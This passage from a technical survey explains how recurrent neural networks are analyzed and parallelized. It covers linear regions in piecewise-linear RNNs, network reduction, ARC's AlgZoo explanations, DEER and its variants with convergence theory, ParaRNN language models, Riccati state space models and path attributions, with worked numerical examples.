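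Fixed points show where a network's stored values are, but not how large a push is needed to change one. In the one-bit tanh memory, the saddle at zero separates the two attractors, so the push must carry the state past zero. With more dimensions, the boundary is usually a saddle's *stable manifold*, the set of all states that converge to the saddle. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* gives an algorithm that constructs this surface piece by piece. In the saddle's region, the surface is flat, and the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of magnitude below 1 give its directions. The algorithm samples points on this piece, runs the network backward until they enter neighboring regions, fits a new piece in each, and repeats.

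A network can be run backward only if every state has just one possible predecessor. The one-unit network with w = −1 fails this condition because both −1 and 1 lead to 0.5. The paper therefore adds a training penalty that favors invertible networks. This is reasonable for a model of a physical system that follows a smooth differential equation, but a network trained on another task may not be invertible.

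### How much nonlinearity a task needs

In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (2026), Manuel Brenner and Georgia Koppe used linear regions to study how networks solve tasks. They trained AL-RNNs with the number of ReLUs, P, ranging from zero to all of the units, and recorded when each symbol appeared.

| Task | Without ReLUs | With ReLUs | Mechanism |
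|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Already good | No significant gain | One slow pattern adds up the evidence |
| Handwritten digits, fed in as a sequence of pixels | Slightly worse | Best at intermediate P | Each digit uses its own group of regions |
| Copying eight symbols after a 200-step delay | Above chance | Often perfect with P = 1 | Storage and recall use different regions |
| Adding two marked numbers | Impossible | Error orders of magnitude lower with P = 1 | Marked inputs trigger a switch |
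| Responding according to a rule | Chance | Nearly perfect with P = 1 | Each rule uses its own region |
| Translating commands into actions (SCAN) | 20–30% correct | Over 99.9% with P = 32 in both encoder and decoder | Commands with "and" and "after" start in different regions |

The sentiment result agrees with the earlier finding of a line attractor. A single pattern with an eigenvalue near 1 accounted for 98% of the variance in the network's state, and a few symbols covered almost all reviews.

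The addition task shows most clearly what a ReLU contributes. At each step the network receives a random number x and a mark m, which is 1 at two steps and 0 at the rest, and it has to output the sum of the two marked numbers. In a linear network, x has the same effect whether or not it is marked, so no choice of weights can solve the task. One ReLU is enough to fix this, because if x is between 0 and 1, max(0, x + m − 1) equals x when m = 1 and zero when m = 0. A linear unit with an eigenvalue of 1 can then add up the results.

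The trained networks used a related method. Brenner and Koppe examined one with two ReLUs and found that its state drifted slowly in one region for most of the sequence. At each of the two marked steps, the state briefly crossed into another region and returned on a shifted path with the same slope. The linear units accumulated the inputs that the ReLUs let through.

In the copy task, a network with one ReLU kept the sequence in one linear region during the delay and moved to the other for recall. Without input, it settled into a cycle of 100 states. The cycle cannot be the whole memory, because its states can distinguish at most 100 of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences. Brenner and Koppe place the memory in the path leading to the cycle, since the sequence determines where the state enters this path and therefore where it is when recall begins. A list of fixed points and cycles would miss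 most of this memory because it describes only where the network ends up.

Training one network on several tasks shows whether different computations share regions. Linear networks solved only two of 11 cognitive tasks, and adding a single ReLU greatly improved performance on nearly all the others. Several tasks came in pairs, one requiring a response towards the stimulus and the other a response away from it. A single boundary separated the two versions in several of these pairs. With only 20 training examples per task, networks with one to eight ReLUs did much better than fully nonlinear ones. With 500 examples, the fully nonlinear networks did best, but they no longer shared regions between tasks.

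Performance at a given P depends on training as well as on what the network can represent. Fully nonlinear networks did worst on the copy task, even though their ReLU units can act like linear ones when their activity stays far above zero. Brenner and Koppe observed that many fully nonlinear networks moved units far from zero in this way during training on the addition task.

### Reducing a large network

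Tamura and Tanaka use their lower limit of Q regions for Q fixed points to recognize when a model cannot be reduced further. A network that reproduces all Q fixed points and visits exactly Q symbols has the smallest possible number of regions.

The limit is not always attainable. The Dadras system, a chaotic system with a four-wing attractor, has five fixed points, but the smallest model found for it used six regions, and the sixth contained no fixed point.

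Their reduction begins with a network of 20 units, ten of them ReLUs, that already performs well. Making one ReLU linear deletes its digit from every symbol, and regions whose symbols become identical merge. The procedure tries making every combination of ReLUs linear but rejects any that would merge two regions with fixed points. Suppose a network visits regions 001, 011 and 111, and only the first and last contain fixed points. Deleting the last digit leaves 00, 01 and 11. Deleting the middle digit as well leaves 0, 0 and 1, so one ReLU remains and each fixed point still has its own region. Deleting the first and second digits instead would leave the symbol 1 for all three regions, so the procedure would reject that combination.

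The merged graph is only a plan, because changing a ReLU changes the dynamics. Tamura and Tanaka therefore retrain the smaller network from the larger one's weights. Each selected unit computes

(1 − a) max(0, u) + a u,

with a rising from 0 to 1 over 200 training epochs or steps, so the unit becomes linear gradually. Meanwhile, the larger network acts as a teacher. The smaller one learns to match its states and the signs of the remaining ReLUs.

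The table compares the success rates of this method and direct training at a small P. The Chua systems are chaotic and have attractors with several scrolls. The memories are the flip-flop tasks that Sussillo and Barak also used.

| Task | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 0% | 15% |
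| 2-bit memory, 4 ReLUs | 48% | 92% |
| 3-bit memory, 6 ReLUs | 29% | 78% |

Each percentage covers 30 random starts. Starts that gave no suitable reduction count as failures, so the retraining figures are not inflated. Retraining takes extra work because it needs a large network first and may try several reductions of it. Even so, Tamura and Tanaka estimate that reaching a first success without retraining takes about 2.7 to 4.3 times as much work on four of the six tasks.

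A model with the fewest linear regions can still have the wrong mechanism. All the retrained memory networks that met the criterion for success had stable points in the right places, but they reproduced only 55% of the expected saddles in the 2-bit task and 41% in the 3-bit task. Networks trained directly reproduced even fewer, 30% and 24%. The missing saddles matter because saddles help determine how a pulse moves the network from one memory to another. On the Dadras system, retrained models placed only 22% of the fixed points correctly, and the larger networks had also misplaced some.

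Retraining also produces a different network, as co-training does in the JSLDS, so the small model may not explain the large one. In the 3- and 4-scroll Chua systems, some retrained models changed the order of transitions specified by the merged graph.

### When the list is too long

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tested how far region-by-region explanation can go. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of small RNNs and transformers, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The group has spent the most time on ReLU networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They have the form

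h_t = max(0, W_hh h_(t-1) + W_hi x_t),

with no constant vector and with an initial state of zero. A linear readout of the last state gives one score for each position.

ARC requires an explanation to predict the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on sample inputs. It also counts, in bits, the facts an analyst has to check. For a full explanation, this count should be no larger than the bits of optimization used to select the network.

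The smallest network in the case study has two hidden units, two inputs and ten parameters, and it makes about one error in 13,000. With two inputs, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The difference between the two scores is linear inside each of six wedges of the input plane. In four of them, ARC only had to check which input has the larger coefficient. The line where the inputs are equal runs through the other two wedges, where the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048. The decision boundary is therefore almost exactly on that line, and its small tilt predicts about the same error rate as the network's. The checks came to about 40 bits, which ARC considers a full explanation.

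This analysis also led to a hand-built network that is always right. The first step stores max(0, x_1) in one unit and max(0, −x_1) in the other. Their difference is x_1, so the second step can compute max(0, x_2 − x_1) and max(0, x_1 − x_2). Subtracting again gives scores of x_2 − x_1 for the first position and x_1 − x_2 for the second. With inputs of 2 and −1, the scores are −3 and 3, so the network correctly picks the second position. The run can follow four symbol sequences, depending on the signs of x_1 and x_2 − x_1, but the formula for the scores is the same for all four.

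For the network with four hidden units, three inputs and 32 parameters, checking every region was no longer good enough. ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. This let it estimate the network's accuracy of 98.5% about as efficiently as random sampling. ARC believes this network is more or less fully explained, but is less certain than it is about the smaller one.

ARC only partly explained the network with 16 hidden units, ten inputs and 432 parameters. The network is 95.3% accurate, and ARC found clear roles for five of its units. Two of them together track the largest input so far, starting from zero. At each step, one unit stores the old maximum, and the other stores the amount by which the new input exceeds it, or zero if it does not. For inputs of 1, 3 and 2, the pair holds (0, 1), then (1, 2), then (3, 0), and the sum is the running maximum each time. The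 other three units compute similar quantities, such as the maximum with one earlier input left out.

Most of the remaining 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not assign them such roles. ARC built a 22-unit network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built network. The errors in the approximate descriptions also grew as the units became more complex. Because the partial explanation did not account for those errors, it did not give a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

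Listing the regions would avoid the approximations, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC points out that the checks would then take far more bits than the weights. At 32 bits per weight, the 432-parameter network takes 13,824 bits, so even one bit per region would take more space than the weights once there were more than 13,824 regions. The two units that track the maximum already produce 1,024 symbol sequences over ten inputs, because each input may or may not set a new maximum.

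The phrase "running maximum" describes all 1,024 sequences. Similarly, the one-ReLU gate for the addition task has 4,950 possible on-off sequences in a run of 100 steps, one for each pair of marked positions, but they all follow the rule that the gate switches on only at the two marked steps. Solving for regions gives exact facts about a network, but explaining the network requires finding the rule that many of those regions share.

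## Linearizing a whole trajectory with Newton's method

DEER linearizes a recurrent network at every state of a run instead of at a few fixed points, and repeats this until the linear recurrence produces the network's states. Lim and colleagues designed it to make recurrent networks faster, not to explain them. Unlike the JSLDS, DEER does not retrain the network, and it works on networks that have no linear regions. Its by-product is a sequence of affine maps that reproduces the states the nonlinear network visits on one input. How quickly DEER finds this sequence depends mainly on whether small disturbances to the network's state die out.

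### A run as a set of equations

To compute all T states at once, DEER starts from a guess s_1, ..., s_T for the whole run. The initial state s_0 = h_0 is known. The *residual* at step t is the one-step error

r_t = s_t − F(s_(t-1), x_t).

The residuals are all zero only if each guessed state follows from the one before it, in which case the guess is the network's actual trajectory. Running the network is therefore equivalent to solving T equations simultaneously.

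Newton's method replaces such equations with their linear approximation at the current guess, solves the linear equations, and repeats the process from the solution. Let Δ_t be the change in s_t, and let J_t be the recurrent Jacobian at the guessed state s_(t-1). To first order, the change turns the residual into r_t + Δ_t − J_t Δ_(t-1). Setting this to zero gives

Δ_t = J_t Δ_(t-1) − r_t, with Δ_0 = 0.

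In general, a Newton step for T states with D units each requires solving a system of TD equations, or a million for 10,000 steps and 100 units. Here each residual involves only two neighboring states. The matrix of the system therefore has identity blocks on its diagonal, the blocks −J_t just below them, and zeros everywhere else, so one can solve it from top to bottom. The result is the linear recurrence above. Adding the changes to the guess gives an equivalent form:

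new s_t = F(s_(t-1), x_t) + J_t (new s_(t-1) − s_(t-1)).

Each step is the first-order expansion of the update around a guessed state. DEER keeps the drift term that the JSLDS leaves out, so its expansion points do not have to be fixed points.

Lim and colleagues derived the same formula in a different way that also covers differential equations. They added the same linear term to both sides of the equation for the states and chose the matrix in that term to cancel the first-order error. Near the solution, the error after each iteration is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the previous error.

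### Three iterations by hand

An example is the one-unit network h_t = tanh(h_(t-1) + x_t) with three inputs of 0.5 and a guess of zero for all three states. Each residual is 0 − tanh(0.5) = −0.462, and the slope at each guessed state is 1 − 0.462² = 0.786. Newton's method changes the first state by 0.462, the second by 0.786 × 0.462 + 0.462 = 0.826, and the third by 0.786 × 0.826 + 0.462 = 1.111.

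| Iteration | First state | Second state | Third state | Largest one-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.826 | 1.111 | 0.243 |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.745 | 0.848 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.462 | 0.745 | 0.847 | 0 |

After one iteration, the third state is 1.111, a value that tanh cannot produce. The linear recurrence used the slope at zero for every step, so it did not capture tanh's saturation. In the second iteration, DEER linearizes around the new guesses, where the slope for the last step is 0.246, and the third state becomes 0.848. The third iteration gives the exact trajectory.

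DEER uses the intermediate linear models only to calculate the nonlinear network's trajectory, so the result keeps the saturation and the interactions between inputs. It stops when the states change by less than a tolerance from one iteration to the next. Lim and colleagues set this tolerance to 10⁻⁴ in single precision and 10⁻⁷ in double precision. They compared DEER's output for a 32-unit GRU over 10,000 steps with that of ordinary sequential evaluation and found only rounding errors. DEER has to linearize again for a different input.

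### Solving the recurrence in parallel

Computing the changes one after another would take as many steps as running the network. DEER is faster because composing two affine maps gives another affine map. In the first iteration above, every step maps s to 0.786s + 0.462. Combining the second and third steps gives 0.619s + 0.826, which takes the first state, 0.462, directly to the third, 1.111.

A *parallel scan* uses this repeatedly. It first combines neighboring steps into maps that span two steps, then combines those into maps that span four, and so on, until it has a map from the initial state to every later one. With enough processors, 1,024 steps take about 10 rounds and a million steps take about 20. The residuals and Jacobians depend only on the previous guess, so a program can compute them for all steps at once.

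Lim and colleagues evaluated an untrained one-unit GRU on sequences of a million steps in 15 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while sequential evaluation took 8.7 seconds. The speedup grew to more than 1,000-fold when they included the gradient. The equations for the gradient are linear once the states are known, so a single scan solves them. In training, the previous solution can serve as the next initial guess.

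DEER's speed advantage shrinks as the state gets larger. With 64 units, it was only about 25% faster in the same kind of test. Combining two steps requires multiplying two 64 × 64 matrices, which takes about 262,000 multiplications, while one sequential step multiplies a matrix by the state, which takes about 4,000.

### Convergence, and why the matrices hardly matter

Newton's method often fails if it starts far from a solution, and Lim and colleagues warned that DEER might fail in the same way. Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs*, proved that in exact arithmetic DEER always finds the correct trajectory in at most T iterations, where T is the number of time steps.

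The proof works forward in time. The initial state is known, so the first iteration makes the first state correct. If the first k states are correct, their residuals and changes are zero, and the recurrence for the next state reduces to Δ_(k+1) = −r_(k+1). This sets the next state to F(s_k, x_(k+1)), which is correct because s_k is correct. Every iteration therefore extends the correct part of the run by at least one step.

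In this argument the Jacobian multiplies a change of zero, so its value doesn't matter. Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues conclude that DEER still converges in at most T iterations if any finite matrices replace the Jacobians. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) shows that several older methods make such a replacement. Picard iteration, which others have used to speed up diffusion models, replaces every Jacobian with the identity matrix. Jacobi iteration uses zero, so it applies the update to every guessed state separately.

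The table shows the third state of the running example for four choices of matrix, again starting from zeros. The last choice, −5, is deliberately absurd.

| Number in place of the slope | After 1 iteration | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slope (Newton) | 1.111 | 0.848 | 0.847 |
| 1 (Picard) | 1.386 | 0.711 | 0.847 |
| 0 (Jacobi) | 0.462 | 0.745 | 0.847 |
| −5 | 9.704 | −13.842 | 0.847 |

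Reaching the correct states is therefore no evidence that the matrices describe how the network responds to changes. This matters for any path attribution that uses the matrices. Their quality affects only the number of iterations, which, according to Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues, depends on how closely the matrices approximate the true Jacobians and on how stable the resulting linear recurrence is.

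The guarantee has little practical value by itself. If DEER needs all T iterations, and each takes about log T rounds, it is slower than running the network step by step. Intermediate values can also become too large for the computer to represent. The proof shows that the first i states are correct after i iterations whatever happens to the rest, so when this happens a program can reset the later states to zero and continue, although it loses any progress on them.

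### Cheaper and more stable versions

Storing full Jacobians for 1,000 units and 10,000 steps requires ten billion numbers, or about 40 gigabytes in single precision. *Quasi-DEER*, which Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues introduced, keeps only the diagonal of each Jacobian. This reduces the storage to ten million numbers and replaces matrix multiplication with elementwise multiplication. Each correction to the guess ignores the units' effects on one another, so the method usually needs more iterations. It still computes the residual with the full network, so it converges to the same states.

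A second method, *ELK*, addresses instability. If the Jacobians amplify errors over many steps, a small residual early in the run can produce a very large correction later. ELK discourages large changes to the guess by adding a penalty of λ/2 times their squared size. Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues show that solving the penalized problem is equivalent to Kalman smoothing, a standard way of estimating states from noisy measurements, with the previous guess serving as the measurements. Their implementation uses the simpler Kalman filter, which a parallel scan can also compute.

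The penalty in effect multiplies each Jacobian by a matrix whose eigenvalues are below 1/(1 + λ). In a one-unit network with a slope of 1.8, setting λ to 1 lowers the effective slope to less than 0.9, so corrections no longer grow from step to step. The disadvantages are that λ needs tuning and that the penalty holds each new guess near the old one.

The table compares the methods for T steps and D units. *Quasi-ELK* combines the diagonal approximation with the penalty. Work is the total computation in one pass over the sequence, and each method except sequential evaluation makes several passes.

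| Method | Work | Memory | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | T D² | D | Very high |
| DEER | T D³ | T D² | Low |
| Quasi-DEER | T D | T D | Low |
| ELK | T D³ | T D² | High |
| Quasi-ELK | T D | T D | Moderate |

Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues trained a GRU to classify worms from recordings of their movements, each 17,984 steps long. Quasi-DEER needed about twice as many iterations per training step as DEER, but finished each training step 2.5 times faster. The whole training run took about 4 hours instead of 11, with similar accuracy. In this experiment they also used the diagonal approximation for the gradients, which makes them inexact.

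The parallel methods had more trouble with a much smaller network, a GRU with three hidden units trained to generate a noisy sine wave by feeding each output back in as the next input. Before training, all four methods converged quickly. After training, DEER and quasi-DEER became unstable and had to reset large parts of the run. DEER took 1,225 milliseconds and quasi-ELK took 221, while sequential evaluation took 96. Because training changed the speed of convergence so much, tests on randomly initialized networks are a poor guide to how DEER will perform on trained ones.

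### Predictable and chaotic networks

The largest Lyapunov exponent explains much of this difference. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, call a system predictable if the exponent is negative, so that small disturbances die out. They studied the function that DEER in effect minimizes, which is half the sum of the squared residuals:

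L(s) = ½ Σ_t |r_t|².

The true run is the only stationary point of L, because the matrix of the Newton system is always invertible. L therefore has no other local minima, unlike the function q that Sussillo and Barak use to search for fixed points, which has many. But L can be almost flat far from the true run, in which case small residuals do not guarantee small errors.

In the chaotic one-unit network with slopes of 1.8 and −1.8, a guess can have tiny residuals and still be far from the true trajectory. Suppose the guess is off by one millionth in the first state but follows the update exactly from then on. Its first residual is one millionth and the rest are zero, yet the error grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step and is as large as the states themselves after about 24 steps. In a network that halves disturbances at each step, the same initial error would fade away, and small residuals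 would mean small errors everywhere.

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues express this with a constant μ, the largest number for which

½ |∇L(s)|² ≥ μ L(s)

holds for every guess s. A small μ means that L may have a very shallow slope even where its value is well above zero. If λ is now the largest Lyapunov exponent, their theorem states that

(1/a) (e^λ − 1)/(e^(λT) − 1) ≤ √μ ≤ min(e^(−λ(T−1))/b, 1).

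The constants a and b allow for products of Jacobians that temporarily grow faster or slower than the exponent implies. In one-unit networks whose slopes all have the same magnitude, both constants equal 1. √μ then never falls below 0.5 for any sequence length if that magnitude is 0.5, but it is below 10⁻²⁵ after 100 steps if the magnitude is 1.8.

From this, they derive that DEER can evaluate a predictable network in time proportional to (log T)², provided errors do not grow too much in the early iterations. One factor of log T comes from the scan and the other from the number of iterations.

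The speed of convergence also depends on how nonlinear the network is. Newton's method begins to converge quadratically once the size of the residual is below 2μ/M, where M measures how fast the Jacobian changes with the state. A purely linear network has M = 0, so DEER solves it in one iteration, apart from rounding errors, even if it is unstable. This is relevant to networks with line attractors, whose exponents are close to zero because they must preserve a running total. Under the theorem, μ can be small for such networks, but DEER may still converge quickly if they operate almost linearly.

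To test the theory, Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues varied the exponent in a family of random recurrent networks. For sequences of 1,000 steps, the number of iterations rose sharply as the exponent passed zero. DEER was about ten times faster than sequential evaluation on the predictable networks and about ten times slower on the unpredictable ones.

They then ran DEER for 30,000 steps on nine chaotic systems and on an *observer* for each one. An observer is a second system that estimates the first system's full state from partial measurements. These measurements continually correct the estimate, which makes the observer stable even when the system it follows is chaotic. The table shows four of the nine systems.

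| System | Exponent of system | Iterations | Exponent of observer | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |
| ABC | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |

The sign of the exponent separates the fast cases from the slow ones, but its size does not predict how slow they are. The Rössler system has the smallest positive exponent in the table and needs almost the maximum number of iterations.

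A network can also pass through unstable regions without losing the benefit. In a noisy system with two stable wells and an unstable area between them, the exponent was slightly negative because the state spent most of its time in the wells. The number of iterations grew more slowly than the sequence length. The usual all-zero initial guess lies in the unstable area, so a better starting point could help further.

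Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues also suggest that if DEER needs about log T iterations, a stable nonlinear network can be interpreted as a stack of about log T linear systems, each of which receives the previous one's states through a nonlinear step. The stack computes the same function as the network, to within the tolerance. But its layers are successive guesses at one run, and the early ones contain states that the network never reaches, such as 1.111 in the tanh example. The layers' matrices also change with the input. The stack therefore gives another way to compute the network's output, which is a weaker result than describing what the network's own units do.

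### Language models with billions of parameters

In *ParaRNN*, a team at Apple used Newton's method to train classical recurrent networks as language models with 400 million, 1 billion, 2.9 billion and 7 billion parameters. The main obstacle was the amount of computation the Jacobians required. Quasi-DEER approximates the Jacobians, but *ParaRNN* changes the network so that the exact ones take little computation.

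In a standard GRU, full weight matrices let every unit of the old state influence every unit of the new one. The *ParaRNN* version, ParaGRU, makes these matrices diagonal, which makes the Jacobian diagonal too. The corresponding LSTM, ParaLSTM, carries two vectors from step to step, so its Jacobian consists of four diagonal blocks. Memory and computation then grow in proportion to the number of units.

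Under this restriction, units can no longer exchange information inside the recurrent cell. A ParaGRU cell with 1,000 units is in effect 1,000 separate one-unit networks that share the same inputs, and only the layers between cells combine information from different units. Each cell is still nonlinear in its own state, but every path through time within a cell stays in one unit.

*ParaRNN* found by experiment that three Newton iterations were enough for these models, and warns that anyone who designs a new cell must check this again. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues attribute the fast convergence to stability, noting that the training procedure limits the size of the weight matrices.

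Parallel evaluation was up to 665 times faster than a simple sequential implementation. At 512 steps, the most optimized version was also faster than Mamba, a widely used linear recurrent architecture, by a factor of 2.6 for ParaGRU and 1.5 for ParaLSTM.

The table shows the results for the largest models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower values are better.

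| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 6.96 billion | 8.62 |
| ParaLSTM | 6.76 billion | 9.16 |
| ParaGRU | 6.76 billion | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 6.89 billion | 9.55 |

The nonlinear networks beat the transformer but not the linear recurrent network. The comparison with the transformer does not isolate the effect of the recurrence, because the *ParaRNN* models also use convolution and gating layers from Mamba. Small single-layer tests show the effect of the nonlinearity more directly. On parity, which is deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, both nonlinear cells scored 100%, while Mamba2 scored 51% and a transformer 53%, close to guessing.

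### Training on chaotic data

A network that has to reproduce a chaotic system must itself be chaotic, so it can't be designed to have predictable dynamics, though that is a reasonable goal for a language model. Hess, Götz and Durstewitz (2026), in *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, solved this problem by making the network stable only during training. Their method, GTF-DEER, applies DEER to a network under generalized teacher forcing, which blends each state with the data before the next update.

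If the data determine the whole state, the residual becomes

r_t = s_t − F((1 − α) s_(t-1) + α d_(t-1)),

where d_(t-1) is the state inferred from the data and α is the strength of the forcing. Each Jacobian now carries a factor of 1 − α. Hess and colleagues prove that the forced network is stable if α exceeds 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the largest factor by which any Jacobian can stretch a vector. The data also provide a good initial guess. With strong enough forcing, DEER finished in two iterations, and the second served only to confirm that the first had converged.

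The proof requires the network to have no more units than there are measured quantities. Networks used for reconstruction usually have more, so the forcing acts on only part of the state. Hess and colleagues found that DEER still converged in the cases they tried, but took more iterations.

Training on data from the Lorenz system was up to 870 times faster than with the sequential method. With this speedup, they could test whether longer training sequences improve a reconstruction. They added a slow rhythm with a period of 15,000 steps to a chaotic system and varied the sequence length while keeping the amount of data in each update the same. Longer sequences gave better long-run statistics. Training on sequences of 32,768 steps took about 10 minutes, compared with an estimated 34 hours for sequential training.

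They also trained piecewise-linear networks on recordings from rodent neurons, using sequences of 50,000 steps, or ten seconds. The median D_stsp was 0.68, compared with 6.2 for a model whose recurrence was linear during training and 50.3 for Mamba-2. These linear models receive the true previous measurement at every training step but have to use their own predictions afterwards. Hess and colleagues consider this difference a major reason for the models' poor results.

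Diagonal Jacobians worked badly in a Lorenz experiment. With all three variables measured, quasi-DEER needed about 100 times as many iterations as full DEER, and D_stsp was about five times higher. With only one variable measured, 14 of 20 runs diverged. In that case the network has to reconstruct the missing variables from how the measured one changes over time, and the approximate gradients leave out the influence of one unit on another. The choice of matrix does not affect the states that DEER converges to, but it can make training fail if the same matrices are reused for the gradient.

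GTF-DEER computes the trajectory of the forced network, which differs from that of the unforced network. With α = 0.5 and a slope of 1.8, the forced network multiplies a small disturbance by 0.9 at each step, so 35% of it remains after ten steps. Without forcing, the disturbance grows 357-fold over the same ten steps. Analyzing how the trained network responds to disturbances therefore requires recomputing the Jacobians without forcing.

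### Limits on parallelizing nonlinear networks

Merrill and colleagues ask whether a better algorithm could make every nonlinear recurrent network as easy to parallelize as a linear one. They measure parallel time by the *depth* of a circuit, the largest number of logic gates a signal must pass through in sequence. A transformer needs a depth of about log n for n tokens. For the longest inputs of current language models, between 64,000 and a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20.

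Linear recurrent networks need only slightly more. Their states are sums of matrix products, which a circuit can compute by combining neighboring matrices, as a parallel scan does. Doing the arithmetic with ordinary logic gates adds a factor that grows extremely slowly with n and is about 3 at these lengths.

For nonlinear networks, the best general bound is much higher. If the number of bits in each value grows in proportion to log n, the known circuits have a depth of about (log n)², or 256 to 400 at the same lengths. Merrill and colleagues show that reducing this depth for all such networks would solve a long-standing open problem in complexity theory. If the number of bits can grow faster, as a power of n, some nonlinear networks cannot be parallelized to a depth of any fixed power of log n, unless every problem that a computer can solve efficiently also has a fast parallel solution,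 which most theorists doubt.

Their proof uses the problem of following a path through a graph. The network reads a list of edges in order and stores the number of its current node. If the next edge starts at that node, the network moves to the edge's end point. Otherwise, it stays where it is. Given the edges 1→3, 2→4 and 3→5, a network starting at node 1 moves to 3, skips the second edge and ends at 5. Starting at node 2, it skips the first edge, moves to 4 and ends there. The effect of each edge depends on the current state, and a linear recurrence with input-dependent matrices cannot directly represent this dependence. In a plain-language summary, Merrill and colleagues conclude that the greater power of nonlinear networks will always come with less parallelism.

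Merrill and colleagues point out that the circuit bound of (log n)² matches the time DEER needs for predictable networks. But the circuit bound applies to all networks with the given precision, including ones on which DEER would be slow, while the DEER result applies only to predictable networks and allows a small error.

### A nonlinear recurrence that needs no iterations

A network can avoid repeated linearization if its nonlinear updates combine as neatly as affine maps do. Farsang, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *Riccati State Space Models*, build such a network from Möbius maps, which have the form

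h → (a h + b)/(c h + d).

Applying two Möbius maps in sequence is equivalent to applying a single Möbius map, whose coefficients are found by multiplying the two maps' 2 × 2 coefficient matrices. For example, applying (h + 1)/(h + 2) twice takes 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.6. Its matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and squaring it gives rows (2, 3) and (3, 5). The combined map is therefore (2h + 3)/(3h + 5), which takes 0 directly to 0.6. A single parallel scan over these matrices can compute all the states exactly, without an initial guess or a convergence tolerance.

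These maps arise from a Riccati equation, in which the rate of change of each unit is a quadratic function of its state:

dh/dt = ε (α + β h + γ h²).

The current input sets all four coefficients. If they stay constant during a step, the state at the end is exactly a Möbius map of the state at the beginning. The map's denominator could reach zero, making the state infinite, so Farsang and colleagues limit the coefficients to ranges that keep the state bounded and make disturbances shrink. As in *ParaRNN*, each unit evolves separately.

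With matching architectures, the Riccati network took 22–33% less time than LrcSSM, a nonlinear model that has a diagonal Jacobian and relies on repeated DEER iterations. The two models had similar accuracy on most of six classification tasks. On one of these, the Riccati network reached 87.4% and LrcSSM 85.2%. The Riccati network was less accurate on the longest sequences, at 83.9% compared with 90.6% for LrcSSM.

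As Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues recount, Hyafil and Kung showed about fifty years ago that parallel processors can speed up linear recurrences, but not recurrences built from rational functions of degree above one. This helps explain why Möbius maps, which have degree one, are special. The result concerns exact computation, so it does not rule out a speedup from DEER, which stops iterating once it reaches a set tolerance.

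Even when a recurrence's maps can be combined exactly, its output may not split into contributions from separate inputs. A Riccati network can track the numerator and denominator of each state with a linear recurrence, and each is an exact sum over paths from the initial state. But the state is their quotient, which does not split into separate contributions this way. An affine recurrence is easy to parallelize because its maps combine exactly, and its output is also easy to split into paths.

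## Computing path attributions from a linearized trajectory

A path attribution needs one affine map for each step of a run. If a network's input selects its matrices, the network already has these maps. For other nonlinear networks, an analyst has to construct them and can do so in many ways. Several of these methods give contributions that sum exactly to the output, but the contributions differ between methods in size, order and even sign.

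### Deleting a contribution and replacing an input

The exact case is the input switched affine network (ISAN) of Foerster and colleagues. Each character x_t selects a matrix W_(x_t) and a vector b_(x_t), and the network computes

h_t = W_(x_t) h_(t-1) + b_(x_t).

A readout matrix W_ro and a constant vector turn the state into logits, one for each possible next character. The character at step s contributes

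κ_s = W_ro W_(x_t) W_(x_(t-1)) ... W_(x_(s+1)) b_(x_s)

to the logits at step t. These terms, the readout constant and a term for the initial state sum exactly to the logits.

In the network trained on Wikipedia text, the readout constant alone gives roughly the overall frequency of each letter. Adding the latest character's term gives roughly the frequencies of letter pairs. One can also add up the terms for all the characters in a word, for example to find how much "higher" contributes to predicting the letters of "than". On average, a character's contribution shrinks quickly over the next ten or so characters and more slowly after that.

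In the "annual reve" example, deleting the terms for "annual" lowers each logit by exactly their sum, whatever the other terms are. If they add 2 to the logit for "n" (as in "revenue") and 0.5 to the logit for "r" (as in "reverse"), deleting them multiplies the odds of "n" against "r" by e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. The probabilities are not sums of such terms, because the softmax that computes them from the logits is nonlinear.

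Replacing a character in the text has a different effect. If a new character takes the place of the one at step s, the state at step t changes by

W_(x_t) ... W_(x_(s+1)) [(W_new − W_old) h_(s-1) + b_new − b_old].

The old character's term includes only b_old, but replacing the character also changes the terms of earlier characters. The terms of later characters stay the same. In the halving network that leaves its state unchanged when the input is zero, replacing the second of three inputs of 0.5 with zero gives a change of 0.5 × [(1 − 0.5) × 0.5 − 0.5] = −0.125, which is half the size of that input's term.

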